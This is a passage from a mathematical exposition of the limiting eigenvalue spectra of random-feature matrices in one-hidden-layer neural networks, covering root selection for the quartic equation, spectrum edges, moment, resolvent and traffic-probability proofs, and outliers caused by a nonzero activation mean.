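Polynomial equations like this are common in random matrix theory. Rao and Edelman's *The polynomial method for random matrices* encodes a limiting spectrum as a polynomial in z and a transform such as g, so that the polynomial for a sum or product of independent random matrices can be computed from the polynomials of the individual matrices. A quartic has four roots at each z, but only one of them is the Stieltjes transform, so the correct root has to be identified.

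Take centred ReLU, scaled so that θ1 = 1, with n0 = n1 = m. At z = 1 the four roots are approximately

1.43, −3.85, −0.667 + 0.695i and −0.667 − 0.695i.

A Stieltjes transform has positive imaginary part above the real axis, which seems to single out the third root. But when z moves slightly above the axis, to 1 + iε, the root near −3.85 also acquires a small positive imaginary part. The sign test therefore leaves two candidates. Piccolo and Schröder point out that the equation has only one solution that is analytic in the whole upper half-plane and behaves like −1/z for large z. The procedure is to find this solution far from the spectrum and follow it inward:

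1. Compute θ1 and θ2 for the activation function, and fix γ and ψ.
2. Start far above the real axis, for example at z = 100i, and find all four roots. In the ReLU example the correct root is close to −1/z = 0.01i. Two of the others have size about 0.12, and the last is near −3.75.
3. Move z in small steps towards x + iε, where x is the point of interest and ε is small. At each step, keep the root that continues the previous one.
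4. The density at x is approximately Im g/π. In the example this gives 0.695/π ≈ 0.221, between 0.276 for Marchenko–Pastur and 0.179 for a linear function.
5. Move along the real axis to the next x, starting from the root just found.

The third step can go wrong where two roots come close together. Ameli, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Free Decompression with Algebraic Spectral Curves*, face the same problem when they extrapolate the spectrum of a small matrix to a larger one. They differentiate the polynomial equation to predict how the root will move, correct the prediction with Newton's method, and shorten the step if the correction fails. In their hardest example, with seven roots, picking a root separately at each point gave a scatter of candidates, while following the root gave a coherent curve that matched the histogram.

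Kanazawa avoids root-finding by iterating. In the notation used here, his update is

g ← −1/(z − (1 − γ(1 + zg))·(θ1 − θ2 + θ2/(1 + θ2s/ψ))),

where s is recomputed from the current g each time. He starts from g = i, averages the old and new values at every step, and stops when the change falls below 10⁻⁷. At the next x he starts from the previous answer. He finds that this reliably tracks the correct solution, although he does not prove that it must.

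A larger ε makes the calculation more stable, but it rounds off the edges of the spectrum and leaves a faint density where there are no eigenvalues. A smaller ε reduces both errors but makes the root harder to follow. Kanazawa uses ε = 3 × 10⁻⁵. Ameli and colleagues compute the density at several offsets and extrapolate to zero, which removes this false density.

### Zero eigenvalues and separate bulks

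If there are more neurons than samples, M has n1 − m zero eigenvalues, and the quartic reproduces their share. Suppose that a share w of the eigenvalues is zero. Near z = 0, g then behaves like −w/z, and 1 + zg tends to 1 − w. For a nonlinear f, the right-hand side of the short form of the equation stays finite only if s does. Since s is g times 1 − γ(1 + zg) and g diverges, the second factor must tend to zero, which gives

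w = 1 − 1/γ = 1 − m/n1.

In a numerical density, these zeros appear as a peak of width ε at the origin. Kanazawa subtracts this peak, wε/(π(x² + ε²)), and rescales the rest before comparing it with a histogram of the nonzero eigenvalues.

If f is linear, the spectrum can have additional zero eigenvalues, because the rank of WX cannot exceed n0. In the equation, s can then diverge, because θ2s/(1 + θ2s/ψ) tends to ψ as s grows. This gives w = 1 − ψ = 1 − n0/n1, and the larger of the two values of w applies. With 1000 neurons, 500 inputs and 10,000 samples, half the eigenvalues of a linear network are zero. Any nonlinearity removes these zeros, because the noise in the equivalent model has full rank.

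If the nonlinearity is weak, the eigenvalues that would be zero without it remain small. For tanh at these sizes, scaled so that θ1 = 1, the noise variance θ1 − θ2 is only 0.07, and the quartic gives two separate bulks. One runs from 0.039 to 0.099 and contains 500 eigenvalues that come almost entirely from the nonlinear part of tanh. The other runs from 0.216 to 5.87 and contains the eigenvalues for the 500 directions that carry the inputs. Kanazawa's simulations show a similar separation in nearly rank-deficient complex matrices, where a little noise keeps the smaller group of singular values away from zero.

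### The edges of the bulk

The edges of the spectrum can be found without computing the whole density. At a real point x above the bulk, g is the average of 1/(λ − x), which is real and negative, so we can write g = −p with p > 0. As x decreases from infinity towards the bulk, p increases from zero.

Take n0 = n1 = m and θ1 = 1. Then γ = ψ = 1, and 1 − γ(1 + zg) simplifies to −zg. Setting z = x and g = −p in the quartic gives

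1 − xp = −(1 − θ2(1 − xp))·xp² + θ2(1 − θ2)·x²p⁴.

Now collect powers of x and let q = 1 − (1 − θ2)p:

θ2·q·p³·x² − q·p·x + 1 = 0.

This is of degree four in p but only of degree two in x, so it is easy to solve for x. Of the two solutions, the relevant one is

x(p) = (1 − √(1 − 4θ2p/q)) / (2θ2p²),

because it behaves like 1/p for small p, as the condition g ≈ −1/z requires.

The function x(p) falls from infinity to a minimum and then rises. Every x above the minimum corresponds to two real values of p, which merge at the minimum. As with the Marchenko–Pastur law, the edge lies where they merge, so the upper edge of the bulk is the minimum of x(p) over the p > 0 for which the square root is real. Near the minimum, x rises with the square of the distance in p, so the density vanishes like the square root of the distance to the edge.

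As θ2 tends to zero, x(p) tends to 1/(p(1 − p)), whose minimum is 4 at p = 1/2. For θ2 = 1, the minimum of x(p) is 27/4 = 6.75, at p = 2/9. Both minima agree with the explicit densities. For centred ReLU, with θ2 ≈ 0.733, the minimum is about 5.77, at p ≈ 0.273.

For other shapes there is a similar shortcut. Let H(s) stand for the right-hand side of the short form, (θ1 − θ2)s + θ2s/(1 + θ2s/ψ). Since 1 + zg = H(s) and s = g(1 − γH(s)), eliminating g gives

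z = (H(s) − 1)(1 − γH(s))/s.

So z is an explicit function of s, and the edges of the spectrum are among its values at its turning points. For θ1 = 1 and θ2 = 0, H(s) = s, and the turning points at s = ±1/√γ give the Marchenko–Pastur edges (1 ± √γ)².

A turning point is not always an edge of the spectrum, as Ameli and colleagues also note for polynomial equations in general. For example, if f is linear, n0 = n1 and m = 2n1, the turning points are (11 + 5√5)/4 ≈ 5.55 and (11 − 5√5)/4 ≈ −0.05. The second cannot be an edge because M has no negative eigenvalues. The lower edge is zero instead.

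The table gives the edges for n0 = n1, with each function scaled so that θ1 = 1. The third column is for m = n1, where the lower edge is always zero, and the last three are for m = 2n1.

| Activation function | θ2/θ1 | upper edge, m = n1 | lower edge, m = 2n1 | upper edge, m = 2n1 | upper/lower, m = 2n1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear, x | 1 | 6.75 | 0 | 5.55 | infinite |
| tanh(x) | 0.931 | 6.49 | 0.016 | 5.31 | about 320 |
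| ReLU, centred | 0.733 | 5.77 | 0.044 | 4.64 | 106 |
| sign(x) | 0.637 | 5.43 | 0.054 | 4.33 | 81 |
| \|x\|, centred | 0 | 4 | 0.086 | 2.91 | 34 |

The choice of activation function changes the upper edge by less than a factor of two, but the lower edge by much more. For a function with another scale, the edges are θ1 times these values. For example, unscaled centred ReLU has θ1 ≈ 0.341, so with m = n1 its upper edge is at 5.77 × 0.341 ≈ 1.97.

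A small θ2 has little effect on the limiting spectrum. The signal term θ2s/(1 + θ2s/ψ) equals θ2s − θ2²s²/(ψ + θ2s). The θ2s part cancels against the noise term, so the equation differs from the Marchenko–Pastur one only by a correction of order θ2². With θ2 = 0.1 and m = n1, the upper edge moves from 4 to 4.04.

### How soon the limit sets in

Pennington and Worah's simulations with five piecewise-linear functions, from linear through ReLU to |x|, show how quickly finite networks approach the predicted density. Their networks had φ = 1 and ψ = 3/2, which means as many samples as inputs and two neurons for every three inputs. For each width they computed the L1 distance

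d = ∫ |ρ_predicted(x) − ρ_simulated(x)| dx.

Half of d is the share of eigenvalues that would have to move for the two densities to agree. The distance d shrank towards zero for all five activation functions, in networks with n0 running into the thousands. This is good evidence that the densities agree in the bulk of the spectrum, even for ReLU and |x|, which these proofs do not cover. It does not test for outliers, because they hardly change d.

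Piccolo and Schröder instead compared the predicted curve with the histogram of a single random network with n1 = 3000 neurons. They used ψ = 5 for tanh, giving 15,000 inputs and 15,000 samples, and ψ = 2 for x³, giving 6000 of each. The histograms follow the theoretical curves in both cases, with and without a random bias. Each histogram comes from one draw, without averaging, so the agreement also shows that the spectrum varies little from one random network to the next.

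The cubic function is the harder test of the two because it occasionally produces very large outputs. Under a Gaussian input, the mean of f⁴ is 10,395, which is 46 times θ1² = 225, whereas for a linear function the ratio is 3. This fourth moment drops out of the limit, and at 6000 samples it adds only about 1.7 to the limiting second moment of 378.

Much smaller matrices can also come close to the limit. Kanazawa simulated his complex version of the signal-plus-noise model with dimensions of order 10 and averaged the spectra of 20,000 random draws. The averages agreed reasonably well with the asymptotic density, apart from a small tail beyond the predicted edge. His matrices contain no activation function, so this measures only how fast the linear model converges. A nonlinear network must also become close to its linear model, and Pennington and Worah's curves are more direct evidence for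 that step.

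## How is the limit proved?

There are three ways to derive the quartic equation for g(z). The moment method computes the average of λ^q over the eigenvalues λ of M, for every q. The resolvent method derives an equation for g directly. Free probability, with its extension to traffic distributions, replaces Y by a sum of simpler matrices with the same spectrum. The moment and resolvent methods both use the earlier ring formula: for k ≥ 2, the product of 2k different entries of Y around a closed ring has a mean close to θ2ᵏ/n0^(k−1). When k = 1, the ring is a single entry squared, which has mean θ1.

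### Walks and graphs

Written out in entries of Y, the mean of the qth moment (1/n1) tr M^q is

(1/(n1·m^q)) Σ E[Y(i₁,μ₁) Y(i₂,μ₁) Y(i₂,μ₂) Y(i₃,μ₂) ⋯ Y(i_q,μ_q) Y(i₁,μ_q)],

where the sum runs over all neurons i₁, …, i_q and all samples μ₁, …, μ_q. Each term is a closed walk of 2q steps that alternates between neurons and samples. We can draw it as a graph with one vertex for every neuron or sample and one edge for every entry of Y. If all the indices differ, the graph is a polygon with 2q sides. If some of them coincide, the corresponding vertices merge and the polygon folds up.

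Every merger removes a free index, which reduces the number of terms by a factor of order n0. Only a merger that splits a ring in two makes up for this loss. A ring of 2k entries has a mean of order n0^(1−k), while two rings with the same total number of entries have a joint mean of order n0^(2−k), which is larger by the same factor. Merging two vertices of one ring splits it. Merging vertices of two different rings that already touch elsewhere does not add a ring, so the loss remains.

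The surviving graphs therefore consist of rings that touch at single vertices, with every edge in exactly one ring. Pennington and Worah call them admissible, and graph theorists know them as cactus graphs. Suppose such a graph has c rings, b of them of length two, and arises from u mergers of neurons and v mergers of samples. Then c = 1 + u + v, and its total contribution is

(1/(n1·m^q)) · n1^(q−u) · m^(q−v) · θ1^b · θ2^(q−b) · n0^(c−q) = θ1^b θ2^(q−b) γ^v ψ^(c−q).

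The matrix sizes enter the result only through their ratios, so every admissible graph contributes at order one.

### The third moment, worked out

For q = 3 the polygon is a hexagon with three neurons and three samples. The admissible graphs are the following.

| Mergers | Resulting rings | Number of graphs | Contribution of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | one ring of six | 1 | θ2³/ψ² |
| two neurons | a ring of four and a ring of two | 3 | θ1θ2²/ψ |
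| two samples | a ring of four and a ring of two | 3 | γθ1θ2²/ψ |
| all three neurons | three rings of two | 1 | θ1³ |
| two neurons and two samples | three rings of two | 3 | γθ1³ |
| all three samples | three rings of two | 1 | γ²θ1³ |

The contributions add up to

θ1³(1 + 3γ + γ²) + 3θ1θ2²(1 + γ)/ψ + θ2³/ψ²,

the formula given earlier without proof. When n0 = n1 = m and θ1 = 1, a linear f gives all twelve graphs weight one, so the third moment is 12. With θ2 = 0 only the five graphs made of short rings remain, and the moment is 5. Centred ReLU gives about 8.62.

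Three neurons can coincide in five ways and so can three samples, which makes 25 patterns in all. The other 13 vanish in the limit. For example, setting i₁ = i₂ and μ₁ = μ₂ turns the product into

Y(i₁,μ₁)³ Y(i₃,μ₁) Y(i₃,μ₃) Y(i₁,μ₃).

These two mergers leave a single ring of four entries, one of them cubed. There are about n1²m² such terms, each with a mean of order 1/n0, so their total after division by n1·m³ is of order 1/n0. If we instead merge i₁ with i₂ and μ₂ with μ₃, we get a product of three squared entries, which contributes to the limit.

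Pennington and Worah also count the admissible graphs for general q. Let ν_j be the number of rings with 2j entries. The number of graphs with u neuron mergers, v sample mergers and these ring lengths is

(1/c) · C(q,u) · C(q,v) · c!/(ν₁! ν₂! ⋯),

where C(q,u) is the binomial coefficient. For q = 4 this yields the fourth moment

θ1⁴(1 + 6γ + 6γ² + γ³) + θ1²θ2²(6 + 16γ + 6γ²)/ψ + (4θ1θ2³ + 2θ2⁴)(1 + γ)/ψ² + θ2⁴/ψ³.

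The coefficients of the fourth moment add up to 55, the number of admissible graphs among the 225 possible patterns. For q = 10, about 1.4 million of the 13.5 billion patterns are admissible. The other patterns are far more numerous, but for a fixed q their number does not depend on the matrix size, and each contributes less by at least a factor of n0. Their total contribution therefore vanishes as the matrix grows.

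### From the moments to the quartic

The moments m₁, m₂, … are the coefficients in the expansion −zg = 1 + m₁/z + m₂/z² + …. We call this series A and can read it as a sum over closed walks that start at a given neuron, with a factor 1/z for every two steps. The corresponding sum for walks that start at a given sample is B = 1 − γ(1 + zg), which is −z times the Stieltjes transform of YᵀY/m.

The first edge of any walk belongs to exactly one ring. If that ring has 2k entries, the walk passes k neurons and k samples on its way round, and at each of them it can make a detour, which is itself a closed walk. The detours contribute a factor AᵏBᵏ, so

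A = 1 + θ1·(AB/z) + Σ_{k≥2} θ2ᵏ ψ^(1−k) (AB/z)ᵏ.

Here AB/z equals −s, where s = g(1 − γ(1 + zg)) is the quantity that shortened the quartic earlier. The sum over k is a geometric series with ratio −θ2s/ψ, and adding it up gives

1 + zg = θ1s − θ2²s²/(ψ + θ2s).

This is equivalent to the short form (θ1 − θ2)s + θ2s/(1 + θ2s/ψ). The argument holds for large z, where the series converges. Both sides are analytic in z, so the equation extends to the whole upper half-plane.

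### The weight of a ring

For Gaussian W and X, Pennington and Worah compute the mean of a ring as an integral. They introduce one auxiliary variable for each entry in the ring and collect these in a matrix Λ. They then integrate out all weights and inputs exactly, which leaves the determinant of I + ΛΛᵀ/n0 raised to the power −n0/2. For large n0 the integral is concentrated near Λ = 0, so they expand the logarithm of the determinant in traces of powers of ΛΛᵀ. Because f has mean zero, a term vanishes unless it contains every auxiliary variable. The trace of (ΛΛᵀ)ᵏ is a sum over closed walks of 2k steps, and the walk that goes once round the ring gives the term they need. The mean is therefore θ2ᵏ/n0^(k−1) to leading order, though they do not bound the remaining terms.

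Benigni and Péché replace the integral by counting, which works for other distributions and comes with error bounds. Take f(x) = x³. Each entry of Y is then a triple sum over input coordinates:

Y(i,μ) = n0^(−3/2) Σ_{a,b,c} W(i,a)X(a,μ) · W(i,b)X(b,μ) · W(i,c)X(c,μ).

The weights and inputs are independent with mean zero, so a product of them has a nonzero mean only if each weight and input in it occurs at least twice. In a ring of four or more entries, the weight W(i,a) can match another weight in the same entry if a = b or a = c. Otherwise it must match a weight in the other entry in the ring that involves neuron i. That entry then contains a new input with coordinate a, which must match an input in the next entry, and so on until the chain closes.

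The number of free coordinates is largest when all 2k entries in the ring share one coordinate and the other two coordinates in each entry are equal. Any of the three coordinates in an entry can be the shared one, and 3 is also the Gaussian mean of f′(x) = 3x². Over 2k entries this gives 3^(2k) = θ2ᵏ choices, since θ2 = 9. There are 2k + 1 free coordinates, the shared one and one for the equal pair in each entry. Each entry carries a factor n0^(−3/2), so the power of n0 is 2k + 1 − 3k = 1 − k, as required.

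A ring of two is the square of an entry. For x³, its six factors can pair freely in 15 ways, so θ1 = 15. In a longer ring, each entry uses one factor for the coordinate shared around the ring. If the power is even, this leaves an odd number of factors in the entry, which cannot all pair up. Even powers therefore contribute to θ1 but not to θ2.

### Why the distribution of the entries does not matter

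In all the leading terms, every weight and every input occurs exactly twice. The limit therefore depends only on their variances, so Gaussian, uniform and random-sign weights with the same variance give the same limit. Higher moments appear only when additional coordinates coincide, and each coincidence makes the term smaller by a factor of n0.

The weighted sum z inside a single neuron is a simple illustration. Its fourth moment is

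E[z⁴] = 3 + (E[W⁴]·E[X⁴] − 3)/n0,

where W and X stand for single entries. For n0 = 1000 this is 3.006 if the weights and inputs are Gaussian and 2.998 if they are random signs. The Gaussian limit is 3 in both cases.

Benigni and Péché first assume the entries are bounded by a constant A and then bound every correction in terms of A and the degree of the polynomial. For entries with unbounded support, they use the tail assumption P(|W| > t) ≤ e^(−ϑt^α) with α > 1. This limits the kth moment to k^(k/α), up to a factor Cᵏ, which is small enough to replace A in the bounds.

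The argument so far concerns mean moments. For a single random network, the variance of each moment is at most a constant times 1/n1², because two walks are correlated only if they share a weight or an input, and such pairs are rare. An average over n1 independent numbers would have a variance of order 1/n1. The 1/n1² bound implies that the moments of one network converge with probability one. The limiting moments grow at most exponentially in q, so they determine the limiting distribution.

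### From polynomials to other functions

To extend the proof beyond polynomials, Benigni and Péché approximate f by its Taylor polynomial at zero. With high probability, all n1·m weighted sums are smaller than (log n1)^(1/2+ε), where ε is a small positive constant, so the approximation has to be accurate only on a slowly growing interval. The error per entry must be smaller than 1/√n1, because an error of fixed size in every entry could change the largest singular value of Y/√m by an amount of order √n1.

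A polynomial of fixed degree cannot achieve this. The degree has to grow like log n1/log log n1 so that the factorial in the Taylor remainder is as large as a power of n1. The proof therefore establishes the moment formula for polynomials whose degree grows with the network.

The remainder is small only if the derivatives of f do not grow too fast. The proof assumes that the nth derivative on [−A, A] is at most C·A^(cn) for all n and all large A, where C and c are constants. The sine satisfies this, since all its derivatives are bounded by one.

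Benigni and Péché also list tanh and the sigmoid among the functions covered, but this appears to be a mistake. The assumption implies that the Taylor series of f converges for every x, but the series of tanh converges only for |x| < π/2. About 12% of standard Gaussian values fall outside that interval, where the Taylor polynomials do not approximate tanh. The theorem still holds for tanh because the resolvent method covers it.

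### The largest eigenvalue

A moment of fixed order q gives only a loose bound on the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. Since λ_max^q ≤ tr M^q, and the trace is n1 times the qth moment, λ_max is at most n1^(1/q) times the qth root of the moment. With 3000 neurons, the factor n1^(1/q) is about 14 for q = 3 and about 1.1 for q = 80. Locating λ_max this way requires q to grow faster than log n1. The number of vanishing patterns then also grows with the matrix, and the bounds on them must account for this growth.

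Benigni and Péché report that their bounds are strong enough to prove that the largest eigenvalue converges to the edge of the bulk when f is odd. For other functions, the quadratic component of f can interfere with this convergence. In their later paper, Benigni and Péché find that the limit of the largest eigenvalue then depends on the distribution of the weights and inputs as well as on f. The bulk is therefore less sensitive to that distribution than the largest eigenvalue is.

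### The resolvent method

Piccolo and Schröder derive the quartic without enumerating graphs. Let G = (M − zI)⁻¹ be the resolvent, so that g = (1/n1) tr G. Since (M − zI)G = I, we have I + zG = MG, and taking the normalised trace gives

1 + zg = (1/(n1m)) Σ_{i,μ} Y(i,μ)·(YᵀG)(μ,i).

The right-hand side is a sum of products of a random variable with a function of that variable and many others. For a standard Gaussian ξ, integration by parts evaluates such a mean as E[ξF(ξ)] = E[F′(ξ)]. The cumulant expansion extends this rule to dependent variables that need not be Gaussian:

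E[Y₁F] = Σ_l Σ_{j₁,…,j_l} (1/l!) κ(Y₁, Y_{j₁}, …, Y_{j_l}) · E[∂^l F/∂Y_{j₁}⋯∂Y_{j_l}].

Here Y₁, Y₂, … are centred variables, F is a function of all of them, and κ is their joint cumulant. For two variables, κ is the covariance. For more variables, it is the part of the mean of their product that smaller groups do not account for, and it is zero if the variables split into two independent groups.

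Suppose first that the entries of Y are independent noise of variance θ1. The leading term is then the one with a single derivative, and

∂(YᵀG)(μ,i)/∂Y(i,μ) ≈ G(i,i)·(1 − (YᵀGY/m)(μ,μ)).

The 1 comes from differentiating Yᵀ and the other term from differentiating G. The diagonal entries of G add up to n1·g, and those of YᵀGY/m add up to tr MG = n1(1 + zg). The result is

1 + zg = θ1·g·(1 − γ(1 + zg)) = θ1s,

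which is the Marchenko–Pastur equation in three lines.

For a network, Piccolo and Schröder show that the only other cumulants that matter are those of rings, and that these equal θ2ᵏ/n0^(k−1) up to a relative error of order n0^(−1/2). They compute these cumulants by writing f as a Fourier integral instead of a Taylor series, so f only has to be smooth and doesn't need a convergent power series. The leading term again links one factor from each entry round the ring and pairs the rest within entries, producing one Gaussian mean of f′ per entry. They also set f to zero beyond a multiple of log n0 from the origin, because with high probability no weighted sum is that large.

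Counting powers shows which terms survive. Each derivative contributes a factor 1/√m, because G depends on Y only through Y/√m, and each free index contributes a factor of order m. For a ring of 2k entries, the prefactor 1/n1, the derivatives, the sums over indices and the cumulant combine to

(1/n1) · m^(−k) · n1ᵏmᵏ · n0^(1−k),

which is of order one. If an index appears three times instead of twice, the term is smaller by a factor of at least √m.

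The longer rings contribute infinitely many terms, but these have a recursive structure. Let U = 1 + zg − θ1s be the total contribution of all rings with four or more entries. The contribution of a ring is −θ2s/ψ times that of the ring with one neuron and one sample fewer. Rings of six or more entries reduce in this way to rings of four or more, which add up to U again. A ring of four reduces to a ring of two, but with weight θ2 instead of θ1. Therefore

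U = −(θ2s/ψ)·(θ2s + U).

Solving for U gives −θ2²s²/(ψ + θ2s), the same expression as the geometric series in the moment method.

This calculation gives the mean of g, and a separate step shows that g for a single network is close to that mean. Given the data, the rows of Y are independent. Replacing one neuron's weights changes one row of Y, which changes g by at most a constant times 1/(n1·Im z). The changes from n1 neurons add up like the steps of a random walk, so their total is at most about 1/(√n1·Im z). Piccolo and Schröder prove a bound of this size for the fourth moment of the fluctuation, first over W with X fixed and then over X with W fixed. These two bounds imply convergence with probability one.

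The same estimate explains why the method, in this form, does not control the largest eigenvalue. At height Im z = ε, a single eigenvalue contributes at most 1/(n1ε) to g. Even at the smallest ε the proof allows, about n1^(−1/4), this is only about n1^(−3/4), while the fluctuations of g can be as large as n1^(−1/4), so the method cannot detect an isolated eigenvalue.

Piccolo and Schröder say that, in the basic model, the method has no significant advantage over the moment method beyond simpler combinatorics. Its main benefit is that adding a random bias to each neuron requires little additional work.

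### Free probability and traffic distributions

The signal-plus-noise model √θ2·WX/√n0 + √(θ1−θ2)·Z gives another way to derive the quartic. Péché proved that this model has the same limiting spectrum as Y. The model is built from independent Gaussian matrices, whose distributions do not change under rotation, so their eigenvectors have no special orientation relative to each other. Free probability can therefore compute the limiting spectrum of their sums and products from the spectra of the individual matrices, and its standard rules give the quartic.

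These rules do not apply to Y itself. For example, if f is the sign function, every entry of Y is 1 or −1, and rotating the rows generally produces other values. Reordering the neurons or samples, however, leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. Dabo and Male therefore use traffic probability, an extension of free probability to matrices with this weaker symmetry.

Ordinary moments correspond to closed walks, but a traffic distribution includes a sum for every connected graph. To compute each sum, we attach a matrix to each edge, multiply the corresponding matrix entries, and add the products over all ways of assigning indices to the vertices. These sums suit entrywise functions well. For example, the cube of an entry of WX corresponds to a neuron and a sample joined by three separate paths, each passing through one input coordinate.

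With this method, Dabo and Male treat weights and inputs whose variances differ from entry to entry. The weighted sum of neuron i on sample μ then has its own variance,

σ²(i,μ) = (1/n0) Σ_a Var W(i,a)·Var X(a,μ).

In the linear-plus-noise decomposition of Y, the coefficient of the linear part at entry (i,μ) is the mean of f′(σ(i,μ)ξ), where ξ is a standard Gaussian.

A single pair θ1, θ2 is no longer enough in this setting, because an activation function can remove the signal at one input variance and keep it at another. For example, f(x) = x³ − 3x has θ2 = 0 when all variances are one. Suppose instead that half of the samples have input variance 2 and the rest still have variance 1. On the samples with variance 2, the mean of f′ is 3·2 − 3 = 3, and the output variance is 66, of which 18 comes from the linear part and 48 from the noise. On the other samples, the output is pure noise of variance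 6.

Dabo and Male prove their result for all odd polynomials jointly, so it also describes two activation functions applied to the same weighted sums. For example, x³ and x³ − 3x have exactly the same noise because they differ only by a linear term. The proof does not cover activation functions that are even, such as |x|. It also does not establish the positions of outliers, although it suggests which small correction to the model should produce them.

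A similar equivalence also holds for matrices without the product structure of WX. *Entrywise application of non-linear functions on orthogonally invariant matrices* (2024) proves that, for symmetric random matrices whose distribution does not change under rotations, applying a function to each entry has the same asymptotic effect on the spectrum as scaling the matrix and adding independent symmetric Gaussian noise. For a function of several matrices, which may be correlated, a linear combination of the matrices replaces the scaled matrix.

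### Networks that mix several activation functions

In all these results, every neuron applies the same function f. In *A Random Matrix Perspective on Mixtures of Nonlinearities in High Dimensions*, Adlam, Levinson and Pennington (2021) let each neuron apply its own function. They draw a parameter b independently for each neuron, which then applies f(·; b). A random bias is the special case f(x + b). Each function has its own parameters θ1(b) and θ2(b), which we compute after centring.

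The proof assumes Gaussian weights and fixed data. It requires only that different samples be nearly orthogonal and that the spectrum of XᵀX/n0 converge. The activation functions must be differentiable almost everywhere and have finite fourth moments, so ReLU is allowed. The proof replaces Y with a Gaussian matrix that has the same correlations, then applies a different version of the resolvent method to it. Deleting one row or column of a large matrix hardly changes the trace of its resolvent, so the trace for the full matrix can be written in terms of itself.

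The result involves two functions of z instead of one:

r = (1/m) tr (K − zI)⁻¹ and r̃ = (1/m) tr [(XᵀX/n0)(K − zI)⁻¹],

where K is the conjugate kernel. In the limit they satisfy

r = E_S[1/(C₀ + S·C₁)] and r̃ = E_S[S/(C₀ + S·C₁)],

where S is a random eigenvalue of XᵀX/n0, and

C₀ = −z + E_b[(θ1(b) − θ2(b))/D(b)], C₁ = E_b[θ2(b)/D(b)],

D(b) = 1 + (1/γ)·(θ2(b)·r̃ + (θ1(b) − θ2(b))·r).

C₁ collects the signal from all the neurons, and C₀ collects the noise. With one activation function and Gaussian data, eliminating r̃ recovers the quartic.

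The averages over b contain D(b) in the denominator, so the spectrum depends on how θ1(b) and θ2(b) are distributed over the neurons, not just on their means. This effect can be small. For example, suppose θ1 = 1 for all neurons, and every neuron in one network has θ2 = 1/2, while in another network half the neurons are linear and the other half compute a rescaled |x|. For equal sizes and Gaussian data, the first three moments of the two networks agree, and the fourth is 22.31 for the uniform network and 22.44 for the mixture. The difference first appears in the fourth moment because, in the admissible graphs, a neuron contributes a factor θ2(b) to each longer ring that passes through it. The second power of θ2(b) therefore requires two rings of four to share a neuron, which first happens in the fourth moment.

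Adlam and colleagues computed the spectrum for ReLU networks with Gaussian biases and with biases that take two values. The predicted densities agreed closely with simulations on 16,384 samples.

They also asked whether mixtures are useful. In their test, ridge regression on the features had to reproduce a random linear function of the inputs with added noise. The training error is

δ² · (1/m) tr [(σ_A²·XᵀX/n0 + σ_ε²·I)(K + δI)⁻²],

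where σ_A² and σ_ε² are the strengths of the linear function and the noise, and δ is the ridge penalty. The linear part of the target brings in r̃, so the spectrum of K is not sufficient for this task. With 192 inputs, 384 neurons and 384 samples, they compared single activation functions at every value of θ2 with mixtures of a linear and a purely nonlinear function. The best mixture had a lower training error than the best single function, and they report the same for the test error when a linear function generates the labels.

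### Assumptions and results compared

The table sets out what each proof assumes about the activation function, the weights and the data, and what it establishes.

| Route | Activation function | W and X | Bulk | Convergence rate | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moments, Pennington and Worah | mean zero, finite moments | Gaussian | yes, by a leading-order calculation | none | not treated |
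| Moments, Benigni and Péché | polynomial, or analytic with a bound on all derivatives | independent entries, tails thinner than exponential | yes | moments of one network vary by about 1/n1 | converges to the edge for odd f |
| Comparison with a linear model, Benigni and Péché | analytic, as above | as above; third moments zero | not the aim | none | limit found, inside or outside the bulk |
| Resolvent, Piccolo and Schröder | smooth | independent entries, all moments finite | yes | error at most n1^(−δ′) for some δ′ > 0, down to Im z of about n1^(−1/4) | not controlled |
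| Traffic distributions, Dabo and Male | odd polynomial | independent entries, variances may differ | yes, jointly for several functions | none | candidate model, no proof |
| Gaussian model and resolvent, Adlam and colleagues | differentiable almost everywhere, may differ between neurons | W Gaussian; X fixed, samples nearly orthogonal | yes | none | not treated |

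## When does an eigenvalue separate from the rest?

The limiting density does not show where any single eigenvalue lies, because each has a weight of only 1/n1. The low moments also hardly depend on a single eigenvalue. With n1 = 1000 neurons, an eigenvalue at 2.2, beyond a bulk that ends at 1.73, adds 0.0022 to the average eigenvalue of M and 0.0048 to the average square.

For the same reason, adding a matrix of fixed rank to Y leaves the bulk unchanged, but it may create outliers. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of outliers that arise during training, starts from the simplest example, in which a rank-one matrix is added to a large symmetric noise matrix. The eigenvalues of the noise matrix fill the interval from −2 to 2, and the only nonzero eigenvalue of the rank-one matrix is β. If β ≤ 1, the largest eigenvalue of the sum stays at 2. If β > 1, it moves to β + 1/β.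 For example, β = 0.9 produces no outlier, while β = 1.5 produces one at 2.17. Probabilists call this threshold the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

A nonzero Gaussian mean of f and a quadratic component of f both add low-rank perturbations to the feature matrix, even if the data are pure noise and the network is untrained. Signal in the data can also create outliers. *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (2024) studies this case.

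### A nonzero mean

Let c = E[f(ξ)] and write f = f° + c, where f° is centred. Then

Y = Y° + c·11ᵀ,

where Y° = f°(WX/√n0) and 11ᵀ is the n1 × m matrix whose entries are all one. On its own, the second term contributes c² to every entry of M. An n1 × n1 matrix with all entries equal to c² has one nonzero eigenvalue, n1c², and its eigenvector weights all neurons equally.

For plain ReLU, the outlier eigenvalue is approximately n1c² = n1/(2π), which is about 159 when n0 = n1 = m = 1000. The centred part of Y and the cross terms shift it by an amount of order one. The bulk ends at 1.97, so the outlier is about 80 times as large as the next eigenvalue. If all three sizes double, the outlier doubles to about 318 and the edge of the bulk stays at 1.97.

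*Hyperparameter Transfer for Dense Associative Memories* (2026) derives the same outlier for a different kind of network, one that stores patterns. In trained networks of this kind with ReLU units, the largest eigenvalue of the hidden-feature Gram matrix grew with network size, while the second-largest, which belongs to the bulk, did not. This growth affects the choice of step size. A random bias in each neuron has a similar effect, because it gives each neuron its own nonzero mean.

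Subtracting c from f removes the outlier. Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Deformed Semicircle Law and Concentration of Nonlinear Random Matrices*, assume a centred and normalised activation function partly to exclude this "trivial spike". One can also keep f unchanged and multiply the kernel on both sides by I − 11ᵀ/m, which removes the constant direction. For a single hidden layer, *"Lossless" Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the two methods are equivalent in the limit.

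The function f has to be centred fairly accurately. With 1000 neurons, n1c² reaches 1 when c is only 0.032, and a perturbation of size 1 is comparable to the bulk. Even when f is perfectly centred, the mean outputs of individual neurons vary by about 0.03.

### The quadratic component

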